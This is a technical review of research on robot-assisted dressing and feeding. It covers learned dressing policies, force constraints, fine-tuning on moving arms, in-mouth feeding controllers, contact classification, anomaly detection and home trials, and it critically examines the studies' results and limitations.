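In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked people to hold still because the sleeve hides the arm from the robot's depth camera. Before dressing began, the camera recorded the bare arm as a point cloud, a set of points in space that outlines the visible surfaces. The robot relied on that recording throughout dressing. For training in simulation, the researchers divided the possible arm poses into 27 ranges, trained a separate policy for each, and then trained a single policy to imitate all 27.

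In 425 trials with 17 people aged 19 to 29, the sleeve covered on average 86% of the whole arm and 71% of the upper arm. Later studies also use these two measures, called dressed ratios. The whole-arm ratio can make a poor result look better than it is, because a sleeve stuck at the elbow scores about 50% on it but 0% on the upper-arm ratio. Only 57% of trials passed a stricter test, which required the sleeve to pass a marker 80% of the way up the upper arm.

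The policy passed that test in all 50 trials on a manikin but did worse with people in a similar pose. Wang and colleagues suspect that some people's arms were outside the range of sizes used in training, and that people moved without noticing.

One participant also moved deliberately during dressing. The robot succeeded when the person lowered the shoulder or elbow by 5 degrees or bent the elbow inwards by 5 degrees, but failed when the person bent it by 10. It also succeeded in all four trials in which the person kept moving the arm by up to 10 centimetres. Eight trials with one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that a lasting change of elbow angle is worse than a larger movement that keeps returning to the starting pose, which makes sense because the robot relies on its first recording of the arm.

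The simulated cloth also concealed some failures. It was stretchier and had less friction than real garments, so the simulated robot could finish the task even while pulling high above the arm, where a real sleeve would catch. Under enough force, the simulated cloth passed through the arm. The training penalty for force began only at about that point, at 1,000 simulator units, which do not convert to newtons, so it did not show how much force a person could comfortably take. Work on better cloth models continues, for example in *Wearing A Coat* (2026), which applies a differentiable clothing simulation to dressing with two robot arms.

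Much of the same team then added a check on force without having to simulate it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, recorded 264 real trials with 11 people and trained a network, d, to predict the force that would follow an action. Its inputs are the current point cloud o, the last few force readings F and the proposed action a. The robot looks for the action that

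maximises π(a | o) subject to d(o, F, a) ≤ τ

where π is the vision policy trained in simulation and τ is the force threshold. In practice, the program samples a set of actions, discards those with a predicted force above τ and runs the remaining one that the vision policy rates most likely. If none remains, it runs the one with the lowest predicted force. This happened at about 4% of steps.

In trials with ten new people aged 19 to 36 and a force threshold of 5.4 N, the filter raised the whole-arm ratio from 0.71 to 0.81 by steering the robot away from positions where the sleeve catches. With the filter, the force exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.089 N, compared with at least 0.34 N for the two policies without it.

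An average over all steps can hide a hard pull. In a trial of 50 steps, if one step reached 9.85 N and the other 49 stayed below the 5.4 N threshold, the average force above the threshold would be (9.85 − 5.4)/50 = 0.089 N. Zhanyi Sun and colleagues also plot the full distribution of forces, in which most readings are below 5.4 N and some are above. All ten people held their arms steady.

### Fine-tuning on arms that move

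Hao and colleagues dropped the requirement of a still arm. Their Force-Modulated Visual Policy learns in five steps.

1. **Training in simulation.** The robot practises on still arms in many poses, because the simulated cloth becomes unstable over a moving one. Its input includes only the part of the arm that the camera can see. The researchers then ran the trained policy more than 8,000 times in simulation and kept 2,514 good attempts, in which the sleeve covered at least 70% of the upper arm and the gripper did not turn inwards too early at the elbow. They trained a fresh policy to imitate these.
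2. **Recording real trials.** The robot dressed eight people in three garments while they made eight different arm movements, for a total of 192 trials.
3. **Scoring progress.** A simulator can calculate how far up the arm a sleeve is, but a camera cannot measure this directly. The researchers therefore showed pairs of images to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both pictures and text, and asked which was closer to a dressed arm. They combined 4,000 of its answers with 4,000 labels that simply preferred the later image of a trial, and trained a network to turn these comparisons into a reward.
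4. **Penalising force.** They subtracted a penalty that grows with the force at the gripper.
5. **Fine-tuning offline.** A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy using only the recordings and their rewards, so the robot did not have to experiment on anyone.

The third step uses two kinds of comparison, which have different weaknesses. Comparing by time treats the later image as the better one, which is usually right, but not if the sleeve has been stuck for half a minute. The vision-language model can recognise a stuck sleeve but gives inconsistent answers when two images look alike. In a test with three people, using both kinds gave an upper-arm ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the model's answers alone and 0.61 for time alone.

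During fine-tuning, the force readings change how the network processes the image. Small added layers take the three components of the force and calculate a multiplier γ and an offset β for each visual feature F:

F′ = γF + β

Suppose a feature has the value 2 when the elbow looks straight. A sideways pull on the gripper might produce γ = 0.5 and β = −1, which changes the feature to 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The same picture can therefore lead to different movements, depending on how the sleeve is pulling. The force readings are noisy because the robot derives them from its joint torques, so the program averages each one with earlier ones. This averaging probably also makes a sudden jerk look weaker at first than it is.

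Like the penalty that Clegg and colleagues used in simulation, the force penalty has a ceiling. The total reward for a step is

r = r_progress − 0.1 × min(1, f/8)²

where f is the force in newtons, and the program keeps r between −1 and 1. A pull of 4 N costs 0.025 and a pull of 8 N costs 0.1, but a pull of 18 N also costs 0.1. Hao and colleagues chose 8 N because 95% of the forces in their recordings were lower. Those recordings came from garments with wide sleeves or stretchy fabric, so they contain few examples of what a hard pull feels like at the gripper.

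### Results in a second simulator

Before the main human study, Hao and colleagues tested the method by moving the policy from one simulator to another with different cloth and force readings. The second simulator, built on *Assistive Gym*, lets the arm move but models it as simple cylinders. They fine-tuned the policy on 204 simulated trials with one body size, five arm movements and two garments. They then tested every method in 1,680 trials with four body sizes, fourteen movements (seven and their reverses) and three garments.

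| Method | Average upper-arm dressed ratio |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with vision and force | 0.64 |
| Same network without the earlier training on still arms | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned with the vision part frozen | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned with vision only | 0.44 |
| Vision policy with the force filter | 0.37 |
| Vision policy without fine-tuning | 0.36 |

Training on still arms helped in tests with moving arms, since the same network did much worse without it. Fine-tuning by plain imitation of the recordings reached only 0.45, probably because many of the recorded attempts were poor.

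An average ratio of 0.64 leaves more than a third of the upper arm bare, and some movements were much harder than others. The ratio was 0.35 when the simulated person scratched their head, barely above the 0.32 of the policy without fine-tuning. It was 0.82 when the person reached for a pocket but 0.33 when they made the same movement in reverse. The arm passes through the same poses both ways, so a robot trained on every pose may still fail because of their order.

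### Why the force filter helped so little

The filter that had worked well with still arms raised the ratio by only 0.01 when people moved their arms. Hao and colleagues explain that the filter predicts the force from the robot's next action, but the future position of a moving arm is uncertain.

The next force depends on what both the robot and the person do, but the prediction d(o, F, a) includes only the robot's action. This matters little when the arm is still, but when it moves, the network can at best predict the force for an average human movement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tight sleeve adds 2 N for every centimetre it stretches, and the robot can stretch it by 1 or 2 centimetres. If the person drops the arm by 8 centimetres in the same step, the sleeve adds another 16 N whichever move the robot chooses. The filter would pick the 1-centimetre move but still allow a hard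 pull of 18 N.

A filter also cannot choose a good action that the vision policy did not sample. If the policy misjudges the elbow's position, most of the actions it samples will lead the wrong way, and the filter will pick the most likely one with an acceptable predicted force. The fine-tuned policy can use rising force as a sign that the elbow is not where it appears to be, and change direction.

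The comparison is not quite fair to the filter, which is mainly meant to limit force. Hao and colleagues compare the methods by how far up the arm the sleeve got and report no forces for these simulated trials. The filter may have prevented some hard pulls without getting the sleeve any further. Their version also applied its 40 N threshold to the total predicted over five steps, so it would have allowed a step with a predicted 35 N if the other four were 1 N each.

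### Twelve people and seven movements

The main study had 12 new participants, aged 21 to 39, and two new garments with long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch. Each person did 22 trials, 14 with the fine-tuned policy, four with the plain vision policy and four with the force filter. Participants copied six of the seven movements from a video and improvised the seventh. A trial ended early if the force exceeded 18 N. Hao and colleagues say they based this limit on the force-filter study, although that study's limit was 15 N.

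Over its 168 trials, the fine-tuned policy averaged a whole-arm ratio of 0.85 and an upper-arm ratio of 0.74. Wang and colleagues got similar results with still arms, though with different garments and people. Each row of the table covers 24 trials.

| Movement | Whole arm | Upper arm |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Using a phone | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Receiving a bottle | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Rubbing the nose | 0.84 | 0.74 |
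| Improvised movement | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Scratching the head | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Lowering the arm | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The improvised movements are the best test of unexpected behaviour in these trials, and the policy handled them about as well as the average movement. This is encouraging, but people who have just copied several videos may improvise movements like the ones they saw.

The robot did by far the worst when the person lowered their arm, which is also what a tired person is most likely to do. If the forearm and upper arm are about equally long, ratios of 0.60 and 0.40 mean that the sleeve covered only about 80% of the forearm on average, so in some trials it did not reach the elbow.

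Hao and colleagues suggest that the sleeve caught beneath a lowered elbow because the arm was hidden and because the participants' hard pulls were unlike anything in the training recordings, which used looser garments. More recordings with narrow sleeves might help with the second cause but would not make the arm visible.

The robot also turned inward too early while a participant scratched their head, even though the researchers had removed every simulated attempt with that fault from the training set. They had filtered attempts on still arms, for which the simulator provided the elbow's exact position. In the real trial, the raised arm stretched the garment across the camera's view, which made the elbow hard to locate. When the participant brought the arm back to its starting position, the gripper was already in front of the body. Recovering would have taken a large detour, and a policy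 trained on good attempts has little practice at such recoveries.

Participants generally agreed that the fine-tuned policy dressed them successfully, used appropriate force, was comfortable and was robust to their movements. They rated it significantly higher than both other methods on the first three statements. On robustness to arm movement, which the method was meant to improve, its advantage over the plain vision policy was not statistically significant, though its advantage over the other method was. With four trials per person for the plain vision policy, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

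The most important omission for safety is force measurements. Hao and colleagues report how people rated the force, but not how often trials reached the 18 N limit or how high the force went. A gentle robot that sometimes gives up and a rough one that usually finishes could both have a dressed ratio of 0.85.

### How far a hand moves in one step

Each step of this robot takes about one second, mainly because the program needs that long to find the garment in the camera image. The distance a hand covers in that time depends on the movement. Haoxiang Sun and colleagues, in their later trials for *Dressing in Motion*, tested arm swings of 20 to 100 centimetres at 0.2 to 1 cycles per second. If those distances run from one end of the swing to the other, the hand covers the distance twice per cycle:

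average speed = 2 × distance × frequency

| Swing | Path of the hand in 1 second | Path in 0.02 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm at 0.2 cycles per second | 8 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 40 cm at 0.4 cycles per second | 32 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 80 cm at 0.8 cycles per second | 128 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 100 cm at 1 cycle per second | 200 cm | 4 cm |

Even the gentlest swing moves the hand 8 centimetres during each of the robot's one-second steps. If only the elbow moved and the hand were 25 centimetres from it, the elbow would turn by about 18 degrees. Wang and colleagues' robot failed after a change of 10 degrees, but it never updated its information about the arm, while the newer robot does so at every step. In a 40-centimetre swing at 0.4 cycles per second, the hand travels well beyond the 20 centimetres in Delgado Bellamy and colleagues' requirement before the robot's next step.

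During that second, the robot's arm still gives way under load, somewhat like a spring, because Hao and colleagues used impedance control. This can soften a pull but cannot guide the sleeve around an elbow that has moved.

They write that the slow steps did not restrict how fast participants moved, and that participants moved naturally. However, their script for the 192 training trials asked people to move more slowly than they naturally would. The policy therefore learned from slow movements, and a spasm would be much faster than any of them.

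### Correcting the path between decisions

*Dressing in Motion* reduces this delay by separating the robot's plan from its response to the arm. The robot learned from 210 demonstrations in which an operator steered it by remote control, all with people who held still. A diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and refines it into a movement like the demonstrated ones, plans a few gripper positions at a time. A faster program, designed to respond more than 50 times a second, then shifts those positions to follow the arm:

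1. It assigns a value to each point on the visible arm by simulating how heat would spread from the shoulder. The values change smoothly along the arm, which helps the program to tell skin from folds of cloth.
2. It selects a patch of 96 uncovered points next to the edge of the garment.
3. It compares this patch with the same region at the time of the plan and calculates the shift and rotation, T, that best aligns the two.
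4. It applies that change to the next planned position, up to a limit.

The limit prevents a sudden lurch if the camera data are wrong. The program scales the correction by

λ = min(1, ρ / (‖log T‖ + ε))

where ‖log T‖ measures the size of the arm's movement, ρ is the largest correction allowed and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the arm shifts by 8 centimetres without rotating and ρ is 2 centimetres (an invented value). Then λ is about 0.25, and the gripper's target moves by 2 centimetres. The other 6 have to wait until the robot plans again. Haoxiang Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how closely the robot can follow fast or large movements. The correction also changes only the gripper's position and leaves its orientation as planned, which may be a drawback when an elbow bends.

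Nine people took part in the main trials, which used a vest, a shirt and a windbreaker. The average dressed ratio was 0.88 with the correction and 0.78 without it, and the whole improvement came from one garment. The 0.78 figure was calculated by averaging the published results.

| | Vest | Shirt | Windbreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| With correction | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without correction | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

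In four regular movements (up and down, side to side, back and forth, and waving), the ratio was 1.00 with the correction and 0.83 without it. When people used a phone, the correction made almost no difference, at 0.77 and 0.76. When they reached out to receive an object, the robot did slightly worse with the correction, at 0.50 compared with 0.60.

These figures rest on very few trials. Haoxiang Sun and colleagues attribute their averages to all 252 trials, but those cover every method they compared. Each method had 36, or about six for each of the six movements. Five complete successes and one total failure would give a ratio of 0.83, so the advantage in each regular movement may be due to a single trial. The benefit with the windbreaker, based on about 12 trials for each version, is more convincing. It also makes sense if that garment left the least room for error of the three.

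In a further 150 trials with the swinging arm, the robot began to make less progress when swings reached 80 to 100 centimetres at 0.8 to 1 cycles per second. At those speeds, the hand moves roughly 3 to 4 centimetres on average in the 0.02 seconds between corrections. Most movements during dressing are probably slower, but a regular swing is easier to follow than one violent jerk because the robot gets many chances to catch up.

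The policy does not use force feedback, which the researchers leave to future work. Their safety limit on the force at the tool was 120 N, more than six times the limit in Hao and colleagues' study. The robot may never have reached 120 N, and participants rated it more comfortable than the other methods. But if a sleeve caught out of the camera's sight, this robot could pull much harder than Hao and colleagues' before the limit stopped it. Combining fast visual correction with a policy that responds to force seems the obvious next step.

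### Movements before the arm is in the sleeve

In both studies, most of the movement happens only after the arm is at least partly in the sleeve. Hao and colleagues assume the person first holds the arm where the robot can reach it. Haoxiang Sun and colleagues warn that movement before the sleeve is on could misalign the hand with the opening. *Do You Need a Hand?* (2023) uses a second robot to hold and guide the person's hand, but its method also starts with the hand already in the sleeve opening, and it requires the shoulder to stay still.

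*A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions* (Camilleri, Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly, 2022) examined the stage that these trials leave out. A robot following a prerecorded path helped 18 people, aged 18 to 34, into a jacket. They did this ten times undisturbed, then ten times while memorising letters on a screen, then ten times with a fire alarm or unexpected questions. An attempt failed if the person missed the moment to put an arm into a sleeve.

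| Condition | Failures in 180 attempts |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 2 |
| Memorising letters | 41 |
| Fire alarm or questions | 9 |

The participants knew the dressing task, had practised it and wanted it to work, and nobody had asked them to move oddly. Yet adding a memory task made dressing fail almost a quarter of the time. Only two people had no dressing failures during the memory task, and they made the most mistakes with its letters. Some participants hurried to get their right arm in, missed the sleeve and then gave up on the left one as well.

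The robot followed a fixed path, so the study did not test how a learned policy would respond. It does show that ordinary distraction can easily make people move in ways a robot's designers don't expect. All participants went through the conditions in the same order and had practised more by the third part, so the effect of the alarm and questions may be larger than nine failures suggest.

The choice of participants is a larger limitation. Hao and colleagues tested no one older than 39 in their two studies, and they do not report testing anyone with a motor impairment. Haoxiang Sun and colleagues report their participants' heights but not their ages or whether they had impairments. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) still relies on the person keeping their arm still, but acknowledges that older people may not be able to do so.

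Hao and colleagues present their large arm movements as a stress test for tremor, spasticity and changes of posture. Lowering the arm is a fair stand-in for a change of posture. But when the sleeve tightens, a young person copying a video can slow down, straighten an elbow to free it or ask the researchers to stop. Someone with spasticity, which makes muscles stiffen involuntarily, may instead pull harder, and someone with very weak arms may be unable to free the sleeve. Zhanyi Sun and colleagues expect their force predictions to work for older people if trained on data from older people, but had not yet tested this.

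## Feeding trials and use at home

A feeding robot touches the person for only a few seconds per bite, but with a fork inside the mouth. Researchers have tested such robots with people who have severe motor impairments, some of them in a cafeteria or at home, so these trials are closer to daily use than the dressing trials with young volunteers. They can show how people move during a meal and which safeguards help. However, the robots hardly use reinforcement learning, so the trials are weak evidence of how a policy trained in simulation would behave when feeding someone.

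### One bite, stage by stage

The same movement can be harmless at one stage of a bite and dangerous at the next.

The robot has to press hard with the fork to pick up food, and Nanavati and colleagues allow up to 50 N over the plate, compared with 1 N near the face. A cough, a head turn or a remark to a neighbour hardly matters at this stage, though a spasm could knock the plate. A badly skewered piece can cause trouble later. *Transfer depends on Acquisition*, a study of skewering strategies, notes that people avoid hitting the tines when they bite a long piece of carrot, so the point where the fork goes in affects how easily they can take the food.

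If the person turns their head as the fork approaches, the fork may reach a cheek instead of the mouth. The fully automatic mode described by Gordon (2023) in *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding* takes an open mouth as a request for food, so a robot using it can mistake speech for a request. A cough or a forward spasm moves the face towards the fork while the fork is still approaching.

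If a person turns their head with the fork in their mouth, the fork presses sideways against the teeth or cheek unless the robot's arm gives way. A person who coughs or wants to speak probably needs the robot to remove the fork, while a person having a spasm needs the fork to move with their head.

As the robot withdraws the metal fork, it pulls against the lips or teeth holding the food. If the jaw closes on the fork itself, the robot pulls on the teeth. Some people have a bite reflex that closes the jaw involuntarily, so a bite does not always mean that the person is ready for the robot to remove the fork.

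### What the tested robots had learned

| System | How the robot moves near the mouth | What it learns from data |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* | Fixed arc, with a hand-tuned response to force | Face detection |
| Jenamani and colleagues | Hand-designed controllers | Mouth tracking and types of contact, from labelled examples |
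| Nanavati and colleagues | Planned paths and a straight line to the mouth, on the user's command | Finding food and choosing how to skewer it |

Only the last system includes a form of reinforcement learning, which it uses to pick up food from the plate. Gordon treats this task as a contextual bandit, a simpler form of the problem a care policy faces. The robot looks at a piece of food, chooses one of a few skewering motions and learns from whether the food stays on the fork. Each attempt is treated separately, whereas a policy that moves an arm also has to handle situations created by its own earlier movements.

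Nanavati and colleagues use an algorithm called LinUCB to choose among seven motions. For each motion it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted chance of success:

score = predicted success + α × uncertainty

In an example with invented numbers, α is 1, a vertical stab has a predicted success of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a tilted stab has a predicted success of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The scores are 0.85 and 0.90, so the robot tries the tilted stab despite its lower predicted success, and learns from the result.

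When a robot experiments with ways to pick up food, a failed attempt may leave a strawberry on the plate, but experimenting near a face could hurt someone. Gordon warns that too much exploration causes failures and unpredictable motion, and that food is hard to simulate accurately. Nanavati and colleagues paused the learning during their cafeteria and office meals to make the robot more reliable. *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani, Nanavati and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also treats the two stages differently, using online learning to pick up food and mouth tracking with contact-dependent control to transfer it to the mouth.

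Policies trained by reinforcement learning have fed simulated people in *Assistive Gym*, but none of the trials in this section used such a policy to control a fork in a real person's mouth. The findings that apply to these policies are mainly about people, such as how hard they push on a fork and what interrupts a meal.

### A robot that takes every push for a bite

Shaikewitz and colleagues tested a feeding robot on 11 able-bodied people aged 22 to 57, using eight foods, from blueberries to cheesecake. A camera locates the mouth once, and the person then has to keep still for about ten seconds while the fork rises in an arc, moves a fixed 18 millimetres into the mouth and waits. The robot treats a vertical force above 0.3 N as a bite and withdraws the fork. It also withdraws the fork if it detects no bite within 1.5 seconds, so the person can easily refuse the food by not biting.

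The arm gives way when someone pushes on the fork. The controller measures the force f and corrects the arm's commanded force by

k_P f + k_I ∫ f dt

where the integral adds up the force over time. On the way in, k_P is 7 and k_I is 20 per second. On the way out, the values for forces along the exit direction drop to 2 and 1. After a steady push of 1 N for a tenth of a second, the correction is therefore 7 + 2 = 9 N on entry but only 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 N on exit. The person can easily steer the fork as it comes in, and the robot can still pull it out when the lips hold on to the food.

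The researchers compared this two-phase controller with one that gave way less, one that gave way more, a robot that stopped outside the mouth, and a human feeder. Each fed 66 bites.

| Method | Successful bites | Person failed to take the bite | Dropped food or poor aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase controller | 62 | 3 | 1 |
| Gives way less | 63 | 2 | 1 |
| Gives way more | 59 | 6 | 1 |
| Stops outside the mouth | 65 | 0 | 1 |
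| Human feeder | 66 | 0 | 0 |

An arm that gives way more easily is not necessarily safer or more comfortable. The most yielding version moved jerkily, and Shaikewitz and colleagues think this is why it failed more often. Participants ranked the two-phase controller above the other two in-mouth versions overall, although it succeeded about as often as the stiffer one. Stopping outside the mouth avoids most of the danger, but many people who need a feeding robot cannot lean forward to reach the food.

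The failures in the table are mild, since the person simply didn't get the food. The robot had a software stop at 3 N, but the study doesn't report how often it triggered or how high the forces went.

This robot cannot tell an intended bite from any other contact. If a cough or a push of the tongue produces 0.3 N in the right direction, the robot withdraws the fork. Withdrawing is often reasonable when something unexpected happens, but it is the wrong response during a spasm. The participants also had to stay still. Shaikewitz and colleagues consider this reasonable for many people who have difficulty moving their heads, but it is less reasonable for people whose heads move involuntarily.

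An earlier system, described in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), modeled the mouth as a rigid elliptical tube and planned a path to avoid its sides. Real lips and cheeks deform, so this method rules out some good paths into the mouth. Six people without disabilities tried the system.

### Telling a spasm from a bite

The feeding robot built by Jenamani and colleagues does not require the person to keep still. Two cameras on its wrist, one above the utensil and one below, supply images to a network that fits a three-dimensional model of the person's head. The robot can then locate the mouth from the rest of the face when the fork hides the lips. On test images with an artificial fork added, the error was 3.7 millimetres, compared with 83 and 110 millimetres for the methods of two earlier feeding robots. The robot updates its estimate five to ten times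 a second.

Jenamani and colleagues recruited fifteen people without mobility limitations to test what this tracking adds. They strapped each participant into a wheelchair and played a sound as the fork approached. Depending on the trial, the participant responded by turning to another person, starting to recite a script or throwing their head forward as an occupational therapist had taught them.

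| Movement | Robot that looks once | Robot that keeps tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Head turn | Often missed the mouth | Followed the mouth |
| Speech | Kept coming and disrupted the speech | Paused while the person was speaking |
| Acted spasm | Kept moving towards the face | Retracted, then resumed when safe |

Participants rated the tracking robot higher in every scenario. A policy trained on a simulated person who held still would probably behave much like the robot that looks once, even if it received fresh camera data throughout, because its training would never have rewarded pausing.

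Once the fork is in the mouth, a classifier identifies the type of contact from the first 100 milliseconds of force and face data after contact begins. If it detects a spasm or a push of the tongue, the robot switches to a controller that keeps the force on the fork as low as possible, so the fork goes where the person moves it. If it detects a bite, another controller takes the fork out.

Jenamani and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of real events of each type that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

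| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| New contacts by people in the training data | 0.90 |
| Contacts by a person left out of the training data | 0.87 |
| Contacts by 14 people in a later, less controlled study | 0.72 |
| The same study, after training on examples from each person | 0.77 |

The drop from 0.87 to 0.72 reflects the same distribution shift that affects learned policies, though this learned component is much simpler. Jenamani and colleagues attribute the drop to new people, a looser procedure and changes to the robot between the two recordings. About ten examples of each type of contact per person recovered only part of the loss. People without impairments acted out these contacts, so the gap may be wider for someone whose spasms look different.

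Some classification errors are more serious than others. If the classifier confuses a spasm with a push of the tongue, the robot yields either way, though it may later bring food to the wrong side of the mouth. If the classifier mistakes a spasm for a bite, the robot starts pulling the fork along its own path while the person's head moves along a different one. None of the four categories covers a reflexive bite, which the robot would probably treat as an intended one.

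The later study compared four versions of the robot that distinguished more or fewer types of contact. When participants aged 21 to 27 acted out a spasm, the version that recognised only bites kept pushing towards its target and produced a significantly higher peak force than the versions that yielded. A version based on Shaikewitz and colleagues' robot treated any contact as a bite and pulled out immediately, and participants found it the least satisfying. The researchers gave each version the true type of contact, so the results show how much the right response helps but don't include errors by the classifier, which scored 0.72.

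The full system then fed 13 people aged 25 to 49 who need help eating. Their conditions included spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. Nine of them could not lean forward to take food outside the mouth. Three have unexpected spasms, and one gags if a utensil presses on their tongue. Participants rated the robot safe and comfortable. The parents of a woman with poor jaw control observed that when she moved her mouth, the robot moved with her.

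The study by Jenamani and colleagues is the strongest evidence so far that in-mouth feeding can work for the people who need it, but it is weaker evidence about rare events. Nanavati and colleagues report that it covered 7 to 13 bites per person, and Jenamani and colleagues give ratings and comments rather than a count of spasms, wrong classifications or hard contacts. One participant called the robot a little too fast, and another called it too slow.

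### Alarms for events without a name

A classifier with four categories assigns every contact to one of them, even a kind of contact that nobody recorded. Anomaly detection avoids this by learning only what a normal bite looks like and raising an alarm when something differs from it. Park, Hoshi and Kemp developed such a detector for robot-assisted feeding using a long short-term memory variational autoencoder.

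The long short-term memory part is a recurrent network, so the detector can judge a reading by what normally happens at that point in the bite. The autoencoder part compresses the sensor readings into a short code and then tries to reconstruct them. For each reading x, it gives an expected value μ and a normal spread σ. Because it has practised only on normal bites, it reconstructs unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the reading, which for a bell-shaped distribution is

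½ ((x − μ)/σ)² + ln σ + a constant

A force of 0.6 N can be alarming while the fork travels through the air but ordinary once it is in the mouth. The other values in this example are invented. In the air, the detector might expect 0.1 N with a spread of 0.1 N, so the reading is five spreads too high and the first term is 12.5. In the mouth, it might expect 0.5 N with a spread of 0.4 N, so the first term is only 0.03.

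The alarm threshold also varies during each bite. The detector estimates the score that is normal for the current stage and adds a margin. Scores are often high when the person takes the food, even in normal bites, because those bites differ a lot at that moment. The approach looks nearly the same every time. A fixed threshold would therefore either cause false alarms at the mouth or miss collisions on the way. A smaller margin catches more real problems but also stops more normal bites.

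Real problems are rare, which makes that trade-off worse because even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous events, gives a false alarm in 5% of normal bites, and one bite in 100 is dangerous. In 1,000 bites it catches 9 of the 10 dangerous events and interrupts about 50 normal bites, so roughly five alarms in six are false. In a meal of 30 bites, the person would have one or two needless stops, and might soon begin to dismiss them without looking.

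An alarm also doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Stopping is the simplest response, and it is appropriate when the fork is well away from the face, but not when the fork is in the mouth during a spasm. A detector therefore works best when a classifier like Jenamani and colleagues', or the person eating, chooses the response. Because the detector needs only sensor readings, engineers could add it to a policy trained by reinforcement learning even if nobody can interpret the policy's network, as long as they have recordings of that policy feeding real people normally.

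### Six meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues left most of these decisions to the person eating. The user controls the robot through a web page on their own phone or tablet, with whatever aid they normally use to operate that device. They tap the piece of food they want, start the transfer when ready and can pause, retry or send the arm back at any time. A program also checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. The arm halts if it receives no all-clear for half a second.

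Five people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, and one community researcher with quadriplegia each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They ate 137 bites in total, typically at one to two and a half minutes per bite. The robot reached a position where the person could eat in every attempt for five participants and in 94% of attempts for the sixth.

Something unplanned happened at every meal. Nanavati and colleagues list each event and who dealt with it.

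| How the person controlled the robot | Bites eaten | Events the user resolved | Researcher interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Stylus | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| Stylus | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| Touch | 30 | 22 | 3 |
| Touch | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Mouth joystick (community researcher) | 14 | 3 | 2 |

In total, users resolved 47 of 71 events, or about two thirds. (The study's text gives the first user's share as 16% and the second's as 88%, but appears to have swapped them.) The total somewhat overstates the users' control, because one person resolved 22 of the 47 events, and more than half of those were pop-ups and browser tabs that covered the robot's controls. Without that person, users resolved 25 of 46 events.

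Most events were unrelated to how people move. The force sensor lost its wireless connection, the fork sat crooked in the gripper, or the robot couldn't find a path to the food. Users typically pressed "retry" or chose another bite, while researchers straightened the fork, moved the plate or restarted software. No coughs or spasms appear in the log. The main unexpected movement was a man leaning forward to meet the fork. The robot then reported a collision with an obstacle just short of its goal, although he could already reach the food. The system was designed for people to eat from the fork, but its obstacle map did not allow for them leaning forward to do so.

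Once, after such an error, he pressed "back" instead of "retry". The arm withdrew, but an automatic setting immediately returned it to his face. Nanavati and colleagues fixed this before the next participant. The episode was harmless, but a convenience feature like this can undo a person's attempt to send the robot away.

The arm twice made a very large, unnecessary swing. The first time, a researcher pressed the emergency stop, but the press did not register, so a colleague shut down the controllers. The second time, the community researcher pressed the button himself and the arm stopped at once. The team later replaced a worn adapter on the button and made the software reject any plan with too much joint rotation. Another participant pressed the emergency stop by mistake, and researchers had to restart the system before she could continue eating.

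### Ten meals in one home

The community researcher then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. A laptop, a mouth joystick and a table at face height left the arm so little room that he compared its movements to threading a needle.

Light caused the most worrying problem. Windows, lamps and white surfaces confused the face detector, which once mistook reflections on the user's forehead for a face. A caregiver solved that by putting a cap on his head. At other times he did not trust the robot to approach by itself because he did not want it near his eyes, so he steered it himself. He later changed the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, which let him control the whole approach with one button.

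The trick was clever and made the robot much less tiring to use, but it also meant that the fork approached without any check on where his face was. The force limit still applied, but it could stop the fork only after contact. He was watching, and if his head had moved, he would have had to stop the fork himself to keep it from touching him.

The robot completed at least 80% of transfers by itself in six of the ten meals, and at least 80% of its attempts to pick up food in five. An occupational therapist judged that he went from being fully dependent at meals to needing someone on standby. He could eat while watching television or while a caregiver did the laundry, but not while working, because he had to monitor the robot.

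The study followed only one man for one week, and he had helped design the system and co-wrote the paper. Researchers set up the robot, monitored its software and stayed for the meals, and Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that their presence affected how he used it. Even so, the robot faced conditions that most studies of assistive robots never include, such as a sunlit bedroom or a crooked plate, and many of the problems that arose would be just as hard for a policy trained in simulation.

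### How far a stop button can protect someone

Users in these trials were able to handle problems by controlling the robot, including some problems that the designers had not foreseen. User control works best when a problem develops slowly and the person can see it, such as a fork aimed too high or an arm that has stopped short. In these cases the user often has information the robot lacks, such as whether they have paused to talk or have finished eating.

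A person may not be able to stop the robot in time when something goes wrong quickly. In most of the campus meals, Nanavati and colleagues let the fork move at up to 12 centimetres per second near the mouth. If a person needs one second to notice a problem and press a button, the fork can travel 12 centimetres in that time. A spasm can also move the person towards the fork, and may take away control of the hand or head they use to press the button.

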